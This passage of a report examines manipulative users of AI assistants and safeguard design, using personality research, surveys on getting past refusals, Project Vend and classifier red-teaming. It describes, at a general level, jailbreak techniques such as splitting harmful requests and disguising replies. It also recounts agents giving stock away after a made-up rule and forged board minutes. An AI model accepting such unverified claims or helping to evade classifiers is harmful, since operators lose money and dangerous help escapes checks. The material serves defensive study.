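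These results favour concrete prohibitions over appeals to values, but an operator would have to write a separate prohibition for every kind of misuse. Köbis and colleagues call this approach the least scalable of their options.

The tests were also easy in that the people who wrote the instructions did not know about the guardrails and could not try again after a refusal. A manipulative user could learn about the guardrails and keep trying, so the same prohibition would probably stop fewer of that user's attempts. This is an inference, because the experiments included no such user.

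### Do the dark traits still matter when the other side is a machine?

No published study appears to have measured people's Machiavellianism or psychopathy and then randomly assigned them to a human or an AI counterpart, so it is unknown whether the difference between more and less manipulative people is larger or smaller when they deal with an AI than when they deal with a person.

There is a good case that the gap between people high in psychopathy and everyone else shrinks when the partner is a machine. Most people hold back from exploiting a human partner because they care about the person or would feel guilty. People high in psychopathy feel less of either, so removing the human should change their behaviour less, and everyone else would become more like them. A trait also has little room to matter when most people already act this way. In the trust game, 66% of ordinary American players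 betrayed the AI, and about 85% of people turn a dial towards profit when given one.

The opposite argument is based on people who behave well mainly because of what others might do to them. In the Zurich trust game, the more antisocial trustees improved their behavior most when the investor could punish them. If a human counterpart is a mild threat, because people can get angry or report what happened, then replacing the human with an AI should worsen antisocial people's behavior the most.

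Espartel and colleagues provide the closest evidence for this view. They measured moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. The AI had an effect by making people feel less judged, and this effect was strongest among people with low moral identity who thought the shop would not find out. People high in the dark traits probably tend to have low moral identity, but the researchers did not measure those traits. The result is also fragile, since its plausible range of −0.58 to −0.01 only just excludes zero.

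The disagreement is about why people hold back when dealing with other people. The traits should matter less with an AI if the main reason is guilt or sympathy, and more if it is fear of consequences. Machiavellianism and psychopathy could also differ from each other here, because Machiavellian people may pay more attention to consequences than people high in psychopathy, although the evidence for this is thin.

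An experiment could settle the question, but it would have to be large. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.20 with cheating a human and not at all with cheating an AI. Researchers would need about 770 people, half paired with a human and half with an AI, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the correlation with cheating an AI were 0.10 instead of zero, they would need about 3,000. The American trust game would have been too small even if it had included a personality questionnaire, because only about 150 second players made a decision.

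Most exploiters, like most people who lie in cheating tasks, would probably have ordinary personalities either way, but the answer would affect how large that majority is. In this invented example, 10% of users are high in the dark traits.

| Scenario | High-trait users who exploit | Other users who exploit | Share of exploiters who are high-trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human counterpart | 40% | 20% | 18% |
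| AI counterpart, traits matter less | 55% | 50% | 11% |
| AI counterpart, traits matter more | 75% | 35% | 19% |

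## What to expect from a manipulative user of an assistant

Nobody appears to have measured people's Machiavellianism or psychopathy and then observed them trying to get past an assistant's safeguards. Every prediction in the table below is therefore inferred from how manipulative people treat other people and how people in general treat machines. The strength rating covers only the evidence about people, so each prediction is less certain for assistants than its rating suggests.

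### Seven predictions

| Prediction | Finding it rests on | Strength | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative users probe more than others where an attempt costs nothing, and the gap narrows where it costs something | More antisocial trustees in Zurich returned 4 francs less than others without punishment and 1.5 francs less with it | Moderate | Trait scores do not predict probing on a service without sanctions, or the gap stays the same once sanctions begin |
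| They make more false claims about who they are or what they want, if the assistant cannot check | About 38% of people low in Honesty-Humility would lie about a private result, compared with 15% of people high in it | Strong | High scorers' uncheckable claims are false no more often than other users' |
| More Machiavellian users behave well until a valuable opening appears | A warning weakened the link between Machiavellianism and cheating (p = 0.045) | Weak | Their misuse starts as early, and for gains as small, as other people's misuse |
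| More psychopathic users make repeated attempts despite warnings | Psychopathy correlated with cheating at 0.15 among people who had read a warning | Weak | After a warning, they try again no more often than other warned users |
| Attempts increase with the size of the gain | Students imagining a negotiation were more willing to use unethical tactics for larger gains | Weak | Attempts do not rise when the assistant gains access to something more valuable |
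| Charm helps manipulative users less in text than in person | High scorers did 12.5% worse than others when bargaining by computer | Weak | At equal experience, high scorers talk an assistant out of its rules more often per attempt |
| Most people who misuse an assistant score below the top tenth on these traits | About 26% of people would lie for a few euros when nobody could tell | Strong | The top tenth accounts for most misuse |

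Most of these predictions follow from one comparison. Suppose an attempt to get past a safeguard has a chance *p* of working and would gain the user *G*. It takes effort worth *c* and carries a chance *q* of a sanction that would cost the user *L*. It also causes guilt or discomfort that the user would pay *g* to avoid. The attempt is worth making if:

*pG* > *c* + *qL* + *g*

A user might have a 5% chance of gaining €20 in return for 10 cents' worth of effort and a 1% risk of losing an account worth €50. The expected gain is €1, and the expected cost apart from guilt is 60 cents. The user will try if they would give up less than 40 cents to avoid the guilt. If the operator imposes no sanctions, that limit rises to 90 cents, and more people will try.

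Machiavellianism and psychopathy both go with a low *g*, so people high in either should try in cases where others hold back. The two groups would differ only if they treated the sanction differently. A planner who expects a chance to gain €500 next month has more to lose from a ban today, so they have a reason to behave well until then. Someone who ignores sanctions acts as if *q* were zero and tries as often after a warning as before.

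Real users do not make these calculations, and some parts of the formula have better evidence than others. Under the formula, the gain should matter as much as the risk, but higher stakes have not always led more people to lie. Evidence for the contrast between planners and people who ignore sanctions is limited. The prediction for psychopathy is only that high scorers will try again after a warning more often than other warned users, not that the warning will have less effect on them.

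### Dark traits and dishonest use of AI

The closest direct evidence comes from questionnaires about cheating with AI at university. Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller (2023), in *HEXACO, the Dark Triad, and Chat GPT*, surveyed 283 students in Austria about three months after ChatGPT's release. They showed the students a paragraph written by ChatGPT and told them that using such text without acknowledging it was misconduct. They asked how willing the students would be to use AI text in their own papers. On average, the students could imagine AI writing 18.5% of a paper.

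In *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad*, Liang, Mao and Reiss (2025) asked 864 students in China how often they had used AI to cheat, including in exams that did not allow it. The table gives the correlations from both studies. All the answers are self-reports.

| Trait | Willingness to use AI text dishonestly (Austria) | Admitted misconduct with AI (China) |
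|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility | −0.27 | −0.38 |
| Psychopathy | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Narcissism | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Honesty-Humility was the strongest predictor in both countries, as it was in the cheating tasks. When Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller analysed nine traits together, only Honesty-Humility still predicted willingness to cheat. The nine traits explained 13% of the variation in willingness between students.

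Greitemeyer and Kastenmüller expected Machiavellianism to be the strongest of the three dark traits, because Machiavellian people see cheating as a means to an end, but it was the weakest. Its gap with psychopathy could be due to chance, since a test based on the published correlations gives a p-value of about 0.06. Hiding the use of AI was also mentioned only in the instructions, not in the questions, so some students may have been thinking of open use.

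Liang and colleagues report that psychopathy and narcissism still predicted misconduct once they had accounted for the other traits, but Machiavellianism did not. That result does not match the study's own correlations, although it would fit the picture of the cautious Machiavellian. Coefficients recalculated from those correlations are about 0.18 for Machiavellianism, 0.20 for psychopathy and 0.03 for narcissism, while the published figures are 0.07, 0.25 and 0.24. The recalculated model also explains about 31% of the variation in misconduct, not the published 49%. One of the two sets of figures must be wrong, so the study is not good evidence that Machiavellianism and psychopathy differ.

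The correlations in China are also higher than the correlation of about 0.2 that Jones and Paulhus found when they observed cheating directly. Part of the difference may come from how willing students are to admit cheating, as in other surveys of student cheating.

Adults outside universities show a similar pattern. Kırcaburun and Özdemir (2026), in *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, surveyed 491 adults about habits such as handing in AI text with few changes. All three dark traits correlated with unethical use, largely through moral disengagement. Moral disengagement gives users a ready excuse, which lowers *g* in the formula.

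That explanation partly follows from how the researchers measured unethical use. One of the three parts of their scale covers excuses for using AI, such as the claim that it differs from traditional misconduct. A person who makes excuses in general will probably agree with that claim, however they use an assistant. The researchers also surveyed people only once, so they cannot tell whether the excuses came before or after the behaviour.

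Studies of "problematic" AI use are much less informative about attackers, because the term usually means compulsive use. Kırcaburun (2026), in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, asked 677 adults about experiences such as failing to cut down. Of the dark traits, narcissism had the strongest link with such use (*r* = 0.29), followed by Machiavellianism (0.19). Psychopathy had no reliable link (0.07). A person can use an assistant compulsively without testing its limits, or attack one while rarely using it.

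The student surveys, like most of the questions about unethical use, concerned using a compliant assistant to deceive someone else, such as a teacher. The answers support the general expectation that people low in Honesty-Humility use AI less honestly, but they cannot show whether such people lie to the assistant, wait for an opportunity or persist after a warning.

### Who tries to get past a refusal, and why

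Many ordinary users have tried to get an assistant to do something it had refused. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. About a quarter of them (231) said they had tried to get output that the chatbot had intentionally refused to give, and about half of that group said they had done so several times.

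Most users had never had a request refused. Of the 338 who had and who answered the follow-up question, 68% had tried to get around the refusal. This fits the prediction that people probe when doing so has no downside, but the survey did not measure personality, so the finding is about people in general.

It also supports the prediction that most people who misuse an assistant, at least in mild ways, have ordinary trait scores. If a quarter of users probe, the top tenth on a trait can make up at most 40% of those who do. If the trait has a correlation of 0.2 with readiness to probe, about 38% of the top tenth would probe, compared with 24% of everyone else, and the top tenth would make up only about 15% of those who probe.

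The users gave three main reasons: entertainment, exploring what the chatbot could do, and getting specific information. Roughly half of those who had tried named each one. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. An operator who treats every repeated request as an attack will therefore misjudge many people who mean no harm.

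Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried (32% compared with 16%). Men also tend to score higher on the dark traits, as Kırcaburun and Özdemir found in their sample, but other differences between men and women could explain the gap.

Curiosity and play also motivate people who spend much more time attacking language models. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who did so in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, including research scientists, an artist, a game designer and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm the models could do.

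Inie and colleagues define this activity, known as red-teaming, as non-malicious. But their sample could hardly have included malicious users, because they recruited people who discussed their attacks openly online and agreed to an interview, and someone planning fraud would do neither. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice (2026)*, based on interviews with researchers who study red-teaming, adds motives that are less personal, including competitions, employers' priorities and a wish to make models safer.

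A user with a harmless motive can still cause harm. Inie and colleagues recall that Robert Tappan Morris wrote the program that brought down the early internet in 1988 just to see whether it was possible. They did not give their interview participants a personality questionnaire, so it is unknown whether volunteer red-teamers score higher on the dark traits than other people.

### Hackers and fraudsters

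*Is there a cybercriminal personality?*, by Weulen Kranenbarg, van Gelder and colleagues, compared the personalities of 261 people suspected of computer crimes such as hacking with those of 260 people suspected of offline crimes and 512 members of the public. It used the HEXACO model, which includes the trait Honesty-Humility.

According to SC Magazine's *Inside the mind of a cybercriminal* (2022), the cybercrime suspects were diligent, conscientious and good at regulating themselves, but scored low on modesty and fearfulness. Modesty is one part of Honesty-Humility, so the low score fits the link between low Honesty-Humility and dishonesty. Their diligence fits a patient attacker better than an impulsive one. Low fearfulness might make the threat of a sanction less effective, though that is an inference.

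This profile may not apply to people who attack assistants. Breaking into a computer network has traditionally required technical skill, which takes diligence to acquire, but anyone who can write a sentence can try to mislead an assistant. The sample also consisted of suspects, so it leaves out anyone who escaped police attention.

Research on offline crime gives some evidence that Machiavellianism and psychopathy lead to different behaviour. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of personality in prisoners, links Machiavellianism mainly to manipulation and deception, and psychopathy to impulsive and violent offences. This suggests that fraud through an assistant would fit Machiavellianism better. But much of the evidence on psychopathy concerns violence, which isn't possible against a chatbot, so the difference in behaviour may be smaller among people who misuse AI.

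Researchers could test the predictions directly by measuring traits before an attack. Sitarz (2026) did this for computer networks in *Personality Influences on Cyber Intrusion Behavior*, where 257 people completed personality questionnaires and 196 of them then worked through a simulated intrusion. A similar study with an assistant would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between a trait and the number of attempts, or about 190 for a correlation of 0.2.

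### How assistants answer people who describe manipulation

How an assistant responds also affects what a manipulative user gets from it. Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Company You Keep*, tested this with 192 messages based on the Short Dark Triad questionnaire. They wrote 64 scenarios about family, friends, romantic partners, work and society, each in a mild, a medium and a severe version. In every message, a user describes something they have done, justifies it and asks the assistant to agree that it was fine.

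The researchers sent the messages to four models from 2024 and 2025, and a fifth model, GPT-4o, sorted the replies into four types. A reply could correct the user by challenging the behaviour, endorse the behaviour, do some of both, or refuse to engage. The table gives the share of replies that corrected the user and the share that endorsed the behaviour.

| Model | Mild: corrected / endorsed | Medium: corrected / endorsed | Severe: corrected / endorsed |
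|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| GPT-5 | 89% / 2% | 98% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 73% / 13% | 88% / 2% | 84% / 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 63% / 23% | 94% / 6% | 100% / 0% |
| All four | 80% / 9% | 95% / 2% | 96% / 0% |

No model endorsed severe misconduct. The endorsements came mostly from Llama and Qwen in reply to mild messages. Qwen endorsed Machiavellian behaviour 15% of the time, more often than any model endorsed any other trait. This suggests that a manipulative user would meet the least resistance when bad intent is hardest to recognise.

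It is unclear whether endorsing a mild message is a mistake. In one mild scenario, a user remembers stepping on ants at age six or seven. In another, a user tells their parents the truth about a brother's risky investments and a sister's spending. Many sensible people would call both normal. GPT-5 told the second user that such honesty was natural, then gave advice on being fair, and the judge counted this as a correction.

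The shares also depend on the judge. The majority vote of three human annotators matched GPT-4o's label on 83% of a sample of 55 replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified about 80% of all replies as correcting the user, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. Most of the difference came from replies that Claude classified as giving mixed signals.

The experiment also differs from an attack. Claude wrote most of the messages and an expert then edited them, so they show how a model and an expert think such users sound. In the messages, users ask for approval of something they have already done. An assistant that criticises a user's past manipulation might still help with the next attempt, particularly if the user lies about its purpose.

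Henestrosa and colleagues review research showing that language models often go along with a user's views even when they should object. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, and it is not established how well the newest resist this kind of social pressure.

### If skill, tools and incentives matter more than personality

A rival view is that attacks on assistants depend on skill, tools and something to gain, and have little to do with personality. *Cyber-offenders versus traditional offenders*, an article by Weulen Kranenbarg for CEP, an organisation of European probation services, gives one reason to take this view seriously. It suggests that the anonymity of the internet may have changed the opportunities for crime, the skills it takes and how offenders see the consequences.

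Knowledge of how to attack language models seems to help manipulative users, but it doesn't seem to be required. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, described by Inie and colleagues, 92 people tried to get language models to break their rules. Those who rated their own knowledge of such attacks more highly tended to succeed more often, but people without special training also succeeded. Attackers also publish methods that work, which lets many others benefit from one person's skill.

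Tools could matter more than traits. Suppose manipulative users make twice as many attempts as other people, while a good tool makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. An ordinary user with the tool would then succeed five times as often as a manipulative user without it. These numbers are invented, but the measured effects of the traits are small, and circumstances can easily outweigh them, as the switch from a human partner to an AI did in the American trust game.

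But incentives cannot be the whole explanation. The tendency to cheat is fairly stable over time, so people facing similar incentives differ consistently in how they behave. Skill mainly affects whether an attempt works, while personality affects whether someone makes it. The two may be hard to separate, because people who keep trying get more practice. Yu and colleagues relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and no study described here measured both skill and the dark traits in people attacking an assistant, so the claim that skill explains attacks better than personality is also untested.

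If the rival view is right, four of the seven predictions survive, as statements about users in general:

- People will probe safeguards when an attempt costs nothing, as a quarter of regular users in Britain already had.
- They will make false claims that the assistant cannot check, because such claims are cheap and may work.
- They will try harder when there is more to gain, which is what a theory based on incentives predicts.
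- Most of them will have ordinary personalities.

The predictions about Machiavellian patience and psychopathic persistence would still describe how some users behave, but trait scores would no longer help to predict who waits and who persists. A professional fraudster has the same reason as a Machiavellian user to wait for a valuable opening, and anyone who can easily open a new account has little reason to stop after a warning. The prediction about charm would no longer matter, because a user with a method that works does not need to be charming.

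## Choosing safeguards that do not depend on the user's honesty

Most people who lie to an assistant probably have ordinary personalities, so an operator gains little from trying to guess who they are. It is more useful to work out what a user could gain by lying to get past each safeguard, and how much that safeguard burdens everyone else.

The table starts with the design that relies most on the user's word. Vetted access comes last because it relaxes the other safeguards for people whose identity the developer has checked.

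| Safeguard | What it takes on trust | Lie it still admits | Honest users who lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's judgement of a stated purpose | The user's whole account | Any plausible false purpose | People whose real purpose sounds suspicious |
| Written rules in the assistant's instructions | The facts that decide whether a rule applies | A false claim that an exception applies, or that someone in charge has changed the rule | People with a good case that the rule does not cover |
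| Classifiers | The purpose of content with both good and bad uses | A harmful purpose behind an innocent-looking request | People whose work resembles misuse, such as chemists |
| Limits outside the model | Whatever the records leave out | A false claim about something nobody recorded | People with missing or wrong records |
| Vetted access | What approved people intend to do | A real professional's false account of a job | People who cannot supply the documents |

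### The assistant's own judgement

Developers train assistants to weigh a request together with the user's stated reason. This allows an assistant to respond differently to a locksmith and a burglar who ask the same question about picking locks. But the assistant usually sees only text. If true and false explanations sound equally plausible, an assistant that refuses half of the liars will also refuse half of the honest users.

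*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how far training alone protects a model against jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to give answers its safeguards should prevent. The researchers built a set of jailbreaks that sought information about chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no protection except its training, blocked 14% of them.

The 86% is a share of the attacks that worked on a model with no safety training, not of all harmful questions. Many of those attacks disguised the request instead of giving a false reason for it. Developers have also released several generations of models since. Still, the result shows how little safety training could do at the time against people who had prepared an attack.

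### Project Vend

Project Vend shows what happens when an assistant's judgement is almost the only safeguard. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make it misbehave, largely for fun.

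In the first phase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, employees talked Claudius into giving them numerous discount codes and some free items, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without checking the cost. Anthropic reports that one employee questioned a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

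The same model refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It was much easier to talk out of money, perhaps because a discount looks like ordinary helpfulness. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with several changes.

| Change | What happened |
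|---|---|
| Newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), with new instructions and tools | The shop handled honest customers much better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Staff could still mislead it. |
| Required checks of price and delivery time before any quote | Prices rose and promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. |
| A second AI agent, the "CEO", to approve financial decisions | Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. |

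Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes, but it is less sure that the CEO helped at all. The CEO denied more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 30% of false stories. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of false stories get past both, but if they always accept the same ones, 30% do.

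The newer models did not fix the basic weakness either. During a vote on the CEO's name, one employee said without evidence that his whole part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius accepted the claim.

The effects of the better models and the stricter procedures are hard to separate because Anthropic kept changing the setup. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have improved the results even if the shop had not changed.

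The Wall Street Journal then tested both versions for three weeks in late 2025. According to the Journal's report, republished by To Vima, the first version followed its rules while it had only a few customers. Then the Journal let nearly 70 journalists into the chat. One cited a nonexistent company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

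The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the CEO agent, rejected price cuts for a while. Then a journalist produced forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that never happened. Both agents accepted them, and everything was free again.

The newer version seems to have been harder to manipulate, since fooling it took forged documents, while a made-up rule had been enough for the older one. But neither version was required to check claims about the board with the people who run the business, which would have been easy. Another explanation, from Anthropic and Andon Labs, is that the conversation had grown so long that the model lost track of its instructions. The model also had fewer guardrails than the one Anthropic offered to the public, so these failures are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would give way.

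### Written rules

An operator can write rules into the assistant's instructions instead of leaving everything to its judgement, but some rules only change which lie a user has to tell. If the assistant may refund only damaged goods, a dishonest user can say the goods arrived damaged. If a manager can make exceptions, the user can claim to have the manager's permission.

A rule works better when it requires a step that the user cannot influence. Claudius had to look up an item's cost before quoting a price, and a customer's story could not change that cost. This may explain why required checks helped the shop more than the CEO's approval did, since the CEO heard about customers mostly from Claudius.

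Wording and position matter too. In the delegation experiments, only a specific prohibition at the end of the user's message worked reliably. A model can also lose track of a rule without anyone lying to it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an AI that manages a shop in San Francisco. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written.

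Strict rules hurt honest people in cases that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. A rule against discussing drug doses, for example, would stop a nurse and a worried parent as well as a poisoner. An exception for nurses would help the nurse, but also anyone who claims to be one.

### Classifiers

A classifier can block a request because of its content, whatever reason the user gives. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example. Their "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the assistant may and may not help with. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals.

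Sharma and colleagues had a language model write thousands of examples of both kinds. They translated and rephrased these, added known types of attack, and used the results to train two classifiers. One scores the user's message. The other estimates, after each word or part of a word the assistant writes, how likely the whole reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the reply.

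In the first major test, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all the questions in a field. An estimated 183 people actively took part, spending about 4,700 hours in total (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

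But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a real product. The researchers then built a more practical version, which blocked 95% of automated attacks, most of which had succeeded against a model protected only by its training. This version refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the model did without it, or about 19 extra conversations in a sample of 5,000, and running it took 23.7% more computation. Human attackers had not tested it.

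*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) later reported two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its reply so that the output classifier missed it. These methods also made the model less capable, with two such attacks cutting Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

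They solved this by scoring each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the question. This increased the compute the classifiers needed by half, so they added a lightweight first stage that scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach back to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a fast first step rejected most of the negative examples.

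In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which calculates a score from the numbers the assistant's own model produces as it writes. This adds almost no computation because the model already produces those numbers. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

| Version | Human red-teaming | Result | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 4,700 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% | – |
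| 2025 practical version | None | Blocked 95% of automated attacks | 0.38 points more than without it | 23.7% on top of the model's own |
| 2026 production version | About 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak, one serious weakness | 0.05% | 3.5% of the earlier design's |

In a million exchanges, a refusal rate of 44% means 440,000 refusals, and a rate of 0.05% means 500. Some of those 500 may be correct, so the number of honest users refused may be lower. Wrongful refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in them for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

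The evidence that the production version reduces cost and refusals is stronger than the evidence that it improves security. Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries to the earlier design, and one in about 198,000 queries to the production version. If both were equally secure, there would still be about a 15% chance of a result at least this favourable to the production version.

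The bounty programme also missed some attacks. Experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Classifiers work best on requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make. They are much less useful for content that helps both honest and dishonest people. For example, a shop or a fraudster could send a message telling customers that a payment has failed, and a classifier that sees only the message has to treat both senders the same way.

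### Limits outside the model

Software around the assistant can enforce limits that hold whatever the user says. An operator can deny the assistant certain tools, cap spending, or require that a request match a record before the action goes through.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant grants $40 refunds on a customer's word, and each false claim has a 3 in 10 chance of success. A liar who makes ten claims about the same order can expect three refunds, or $120. If the shop's software accepts only one claim per order, the expected gain falls to 0.3 × $40, or $12. If refunds then depend on a record check that approves 1% of false claims, the expected gain falls to 0.01 × $40, or 40 cents.

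The limit has to apply to claims as well as payments. If the shop paid only one refund per order but let the liar keep trying, the liar would have a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰), worth about $39 on average.

Honest customers also lose something. Suppose 100 of them are each owed $40. The assistant wrongly refuses one in ten true claims, but customers can try again. The shop's records are wrong or missing for five of the 100.

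| Rule | One liar's expected gain | Lost by 100 honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's word, up to ten claims | $120 | Almost nothing |
| Customer's word, one claim per order | $12 | $400 |
| Record check, one claim per order | $0.40 | $200 |

In this example, the record check is better than the one-claim rule for everyone except the liar. Letting staff review failed claims would help the five customers with bad records. But liars can appeal too, so the reviewer needs evidence, such as a photograph or a courier's report, and not just a more detailed account.

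The check should also work regardless of the user's personality, because even someone who feels no guilt about lying has little to gain from a lie worth 40 cents on average. This is an inference, and it assumes that people notice when lying stops being profitable.

Records cannot settle every claim a user makes. A delivery record shows that a parcel arrived, but not whether the vase inside was broken. Someone who has stolen a customer's password can also make claims that match the records.

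Spending caps cover some of these gaps, because they limit the loss even when a lie succeeds. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, which summarises the Journal's report, Claudius began with $1,000 and could make individual purchases of up to $80 on its own. Twelve purchases at that limit would use up $960, so a cap on each purchase does little without a cap on the total.

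Caps on purchases also don't prevent giveaways. Claudius controlled its own prices, so customers could empty the shop without Claudius buying anything. A minimum price set in the checkout software would have stopped that, but it would also have blocked some sensible discounts on old stock.

### Vetted access for professionals

Some professionals need help that an assistant should refuse to most people. A security tester hired by a bank may ask for the same attack code as someone planning to rob it. Vetted access checks who the user is, so the assistant does not have to rely on what they say in the conversation.

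Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three tiers for security work.

| Tier | Who can apply | What they must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID, plus registration details for an organisation | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The above, plus proof of expertise such as an accreditation or, for some applicants, a redacted test report | Two weeks, currently longer |
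| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | The above, plus authority to test critical systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

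Parts of the process still depend on users' honesty. Applicants for the higher tiers attest that they carry out background checks, and in-house testing teams confirm that someone with authority approves each test. Anthropic also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and any request with a stated malicious intent, though a dishonest user would not state that intent.

OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, with a Blue tier open to individuals and organisations and a Red tier for organisations only. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals go through a government ID check and the kind of identity checks banks use. OpenAI also looks at signals such as the condition of the device. An outside company, Persona, does the verification.

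Individuals must also register a physical security key, a small device that proves at each login that its holder is present. The ID check links a real person to the account, and the key makes it harder for anyone else to use it later. Without the key, an attacker could skip the vetting by stealing an approved user's password.

Approval does not remove every safeguard. Daybreak's reduced refusals are off by default, and turning them on leaves other restrictions in place. OpenAI also accepts requests to its most specialised security model only from network addresses on an approved list.

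The same approach has spread to biology. OpenAI offers a life sciences model to eligible organisations through trusted access (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026) and extends it to university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists this kind of access as one of several safeguards, alongside limits on the model's behaviour.

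The schemes can shut out people with good reasons to use them. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access because of a fault in its verification process, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Anthropic's classifiers may still block legitimate work by approved users.

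Verifying a user's identity also reveals little about their intentions. A qualified tester can use approved access against a system they have no permission to test. If manipulative people can plan patiently, some could complete the paperwork, though this is an inference from weak evidence. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the measures are not expected to prevent all misuse. There is little public evidence of how often approved users abuse their access, so it is hard to tell how much the checks achieve beyond discouraging people who want to stay anonymous.

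### When to trust the user

There is a good case for trusting users more. Most requests are harmless, and strict checks slow innocent users down, reduce their privacy and sometimes deny them access. Even users who try to get around a refusal are often curious rather than malicious. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that identity checks may make AI services harder to use and drive some users elsewhere. If those users move to an assistant with weaker safeguards, the checks may not reduce misuse.

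The case for strict checks is that a few liars can do a lot of damage, especially if they can repeat or share a successful lie. A shop that pays $120 to anyone with a good story will probably also attract more liars.

Which side is right depends mainly on how common harmful lies are and how much damage each one does. In the refund example, trusting the customer costs the shop $120 per liar. The record check costs 40 cents per liar, plus $200 for every 100 honest customers. Trust is therefore cheaper when there are fewer than about 1.7 liars for every 100 honest customers.

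However, the shop loses money to liars, while honest customers bear most of the burden of the check. A shop that considers only its own losses will choose the check even when trusting customers would be better overall.

The same calculation favours strict checks when a single successful lie could be disastrous. Suppose one request in a million is a dangerous lie, and a classifier stops 90% of these lies but also refuses 500 honest requests per million. If each refusal costs the user $5 in lost time, the refusals cost $2,500 per million requests. The classifier is worth having if a successful lie would do more than about $2,800 of harm. With the 2025 prototype's refusal rate, the harm would have to exceed about $2.4 million.

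Help with a chemical weapon could do far more harm than either figure, so a strict classifier is justified even though nearly everyone it stops may be honest. At the other extreme, checking every customer who asks for a free bag of crisps would cost more than the crisps.

Many cases fall between these extremes, and an operator can often combine trust with a cap. The shop could grant each customer one $40 refund a year on their word and check the records after that. Most honest customers with a missing record would lose nothing, and a liar would gain at most $40 a year from each account. The cap only works if accounts are hard to create, because a liar who can open a new one in two minutes can collect $40 as often as they like.

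## Monitoring and sanctions, and whether to screen users by personality

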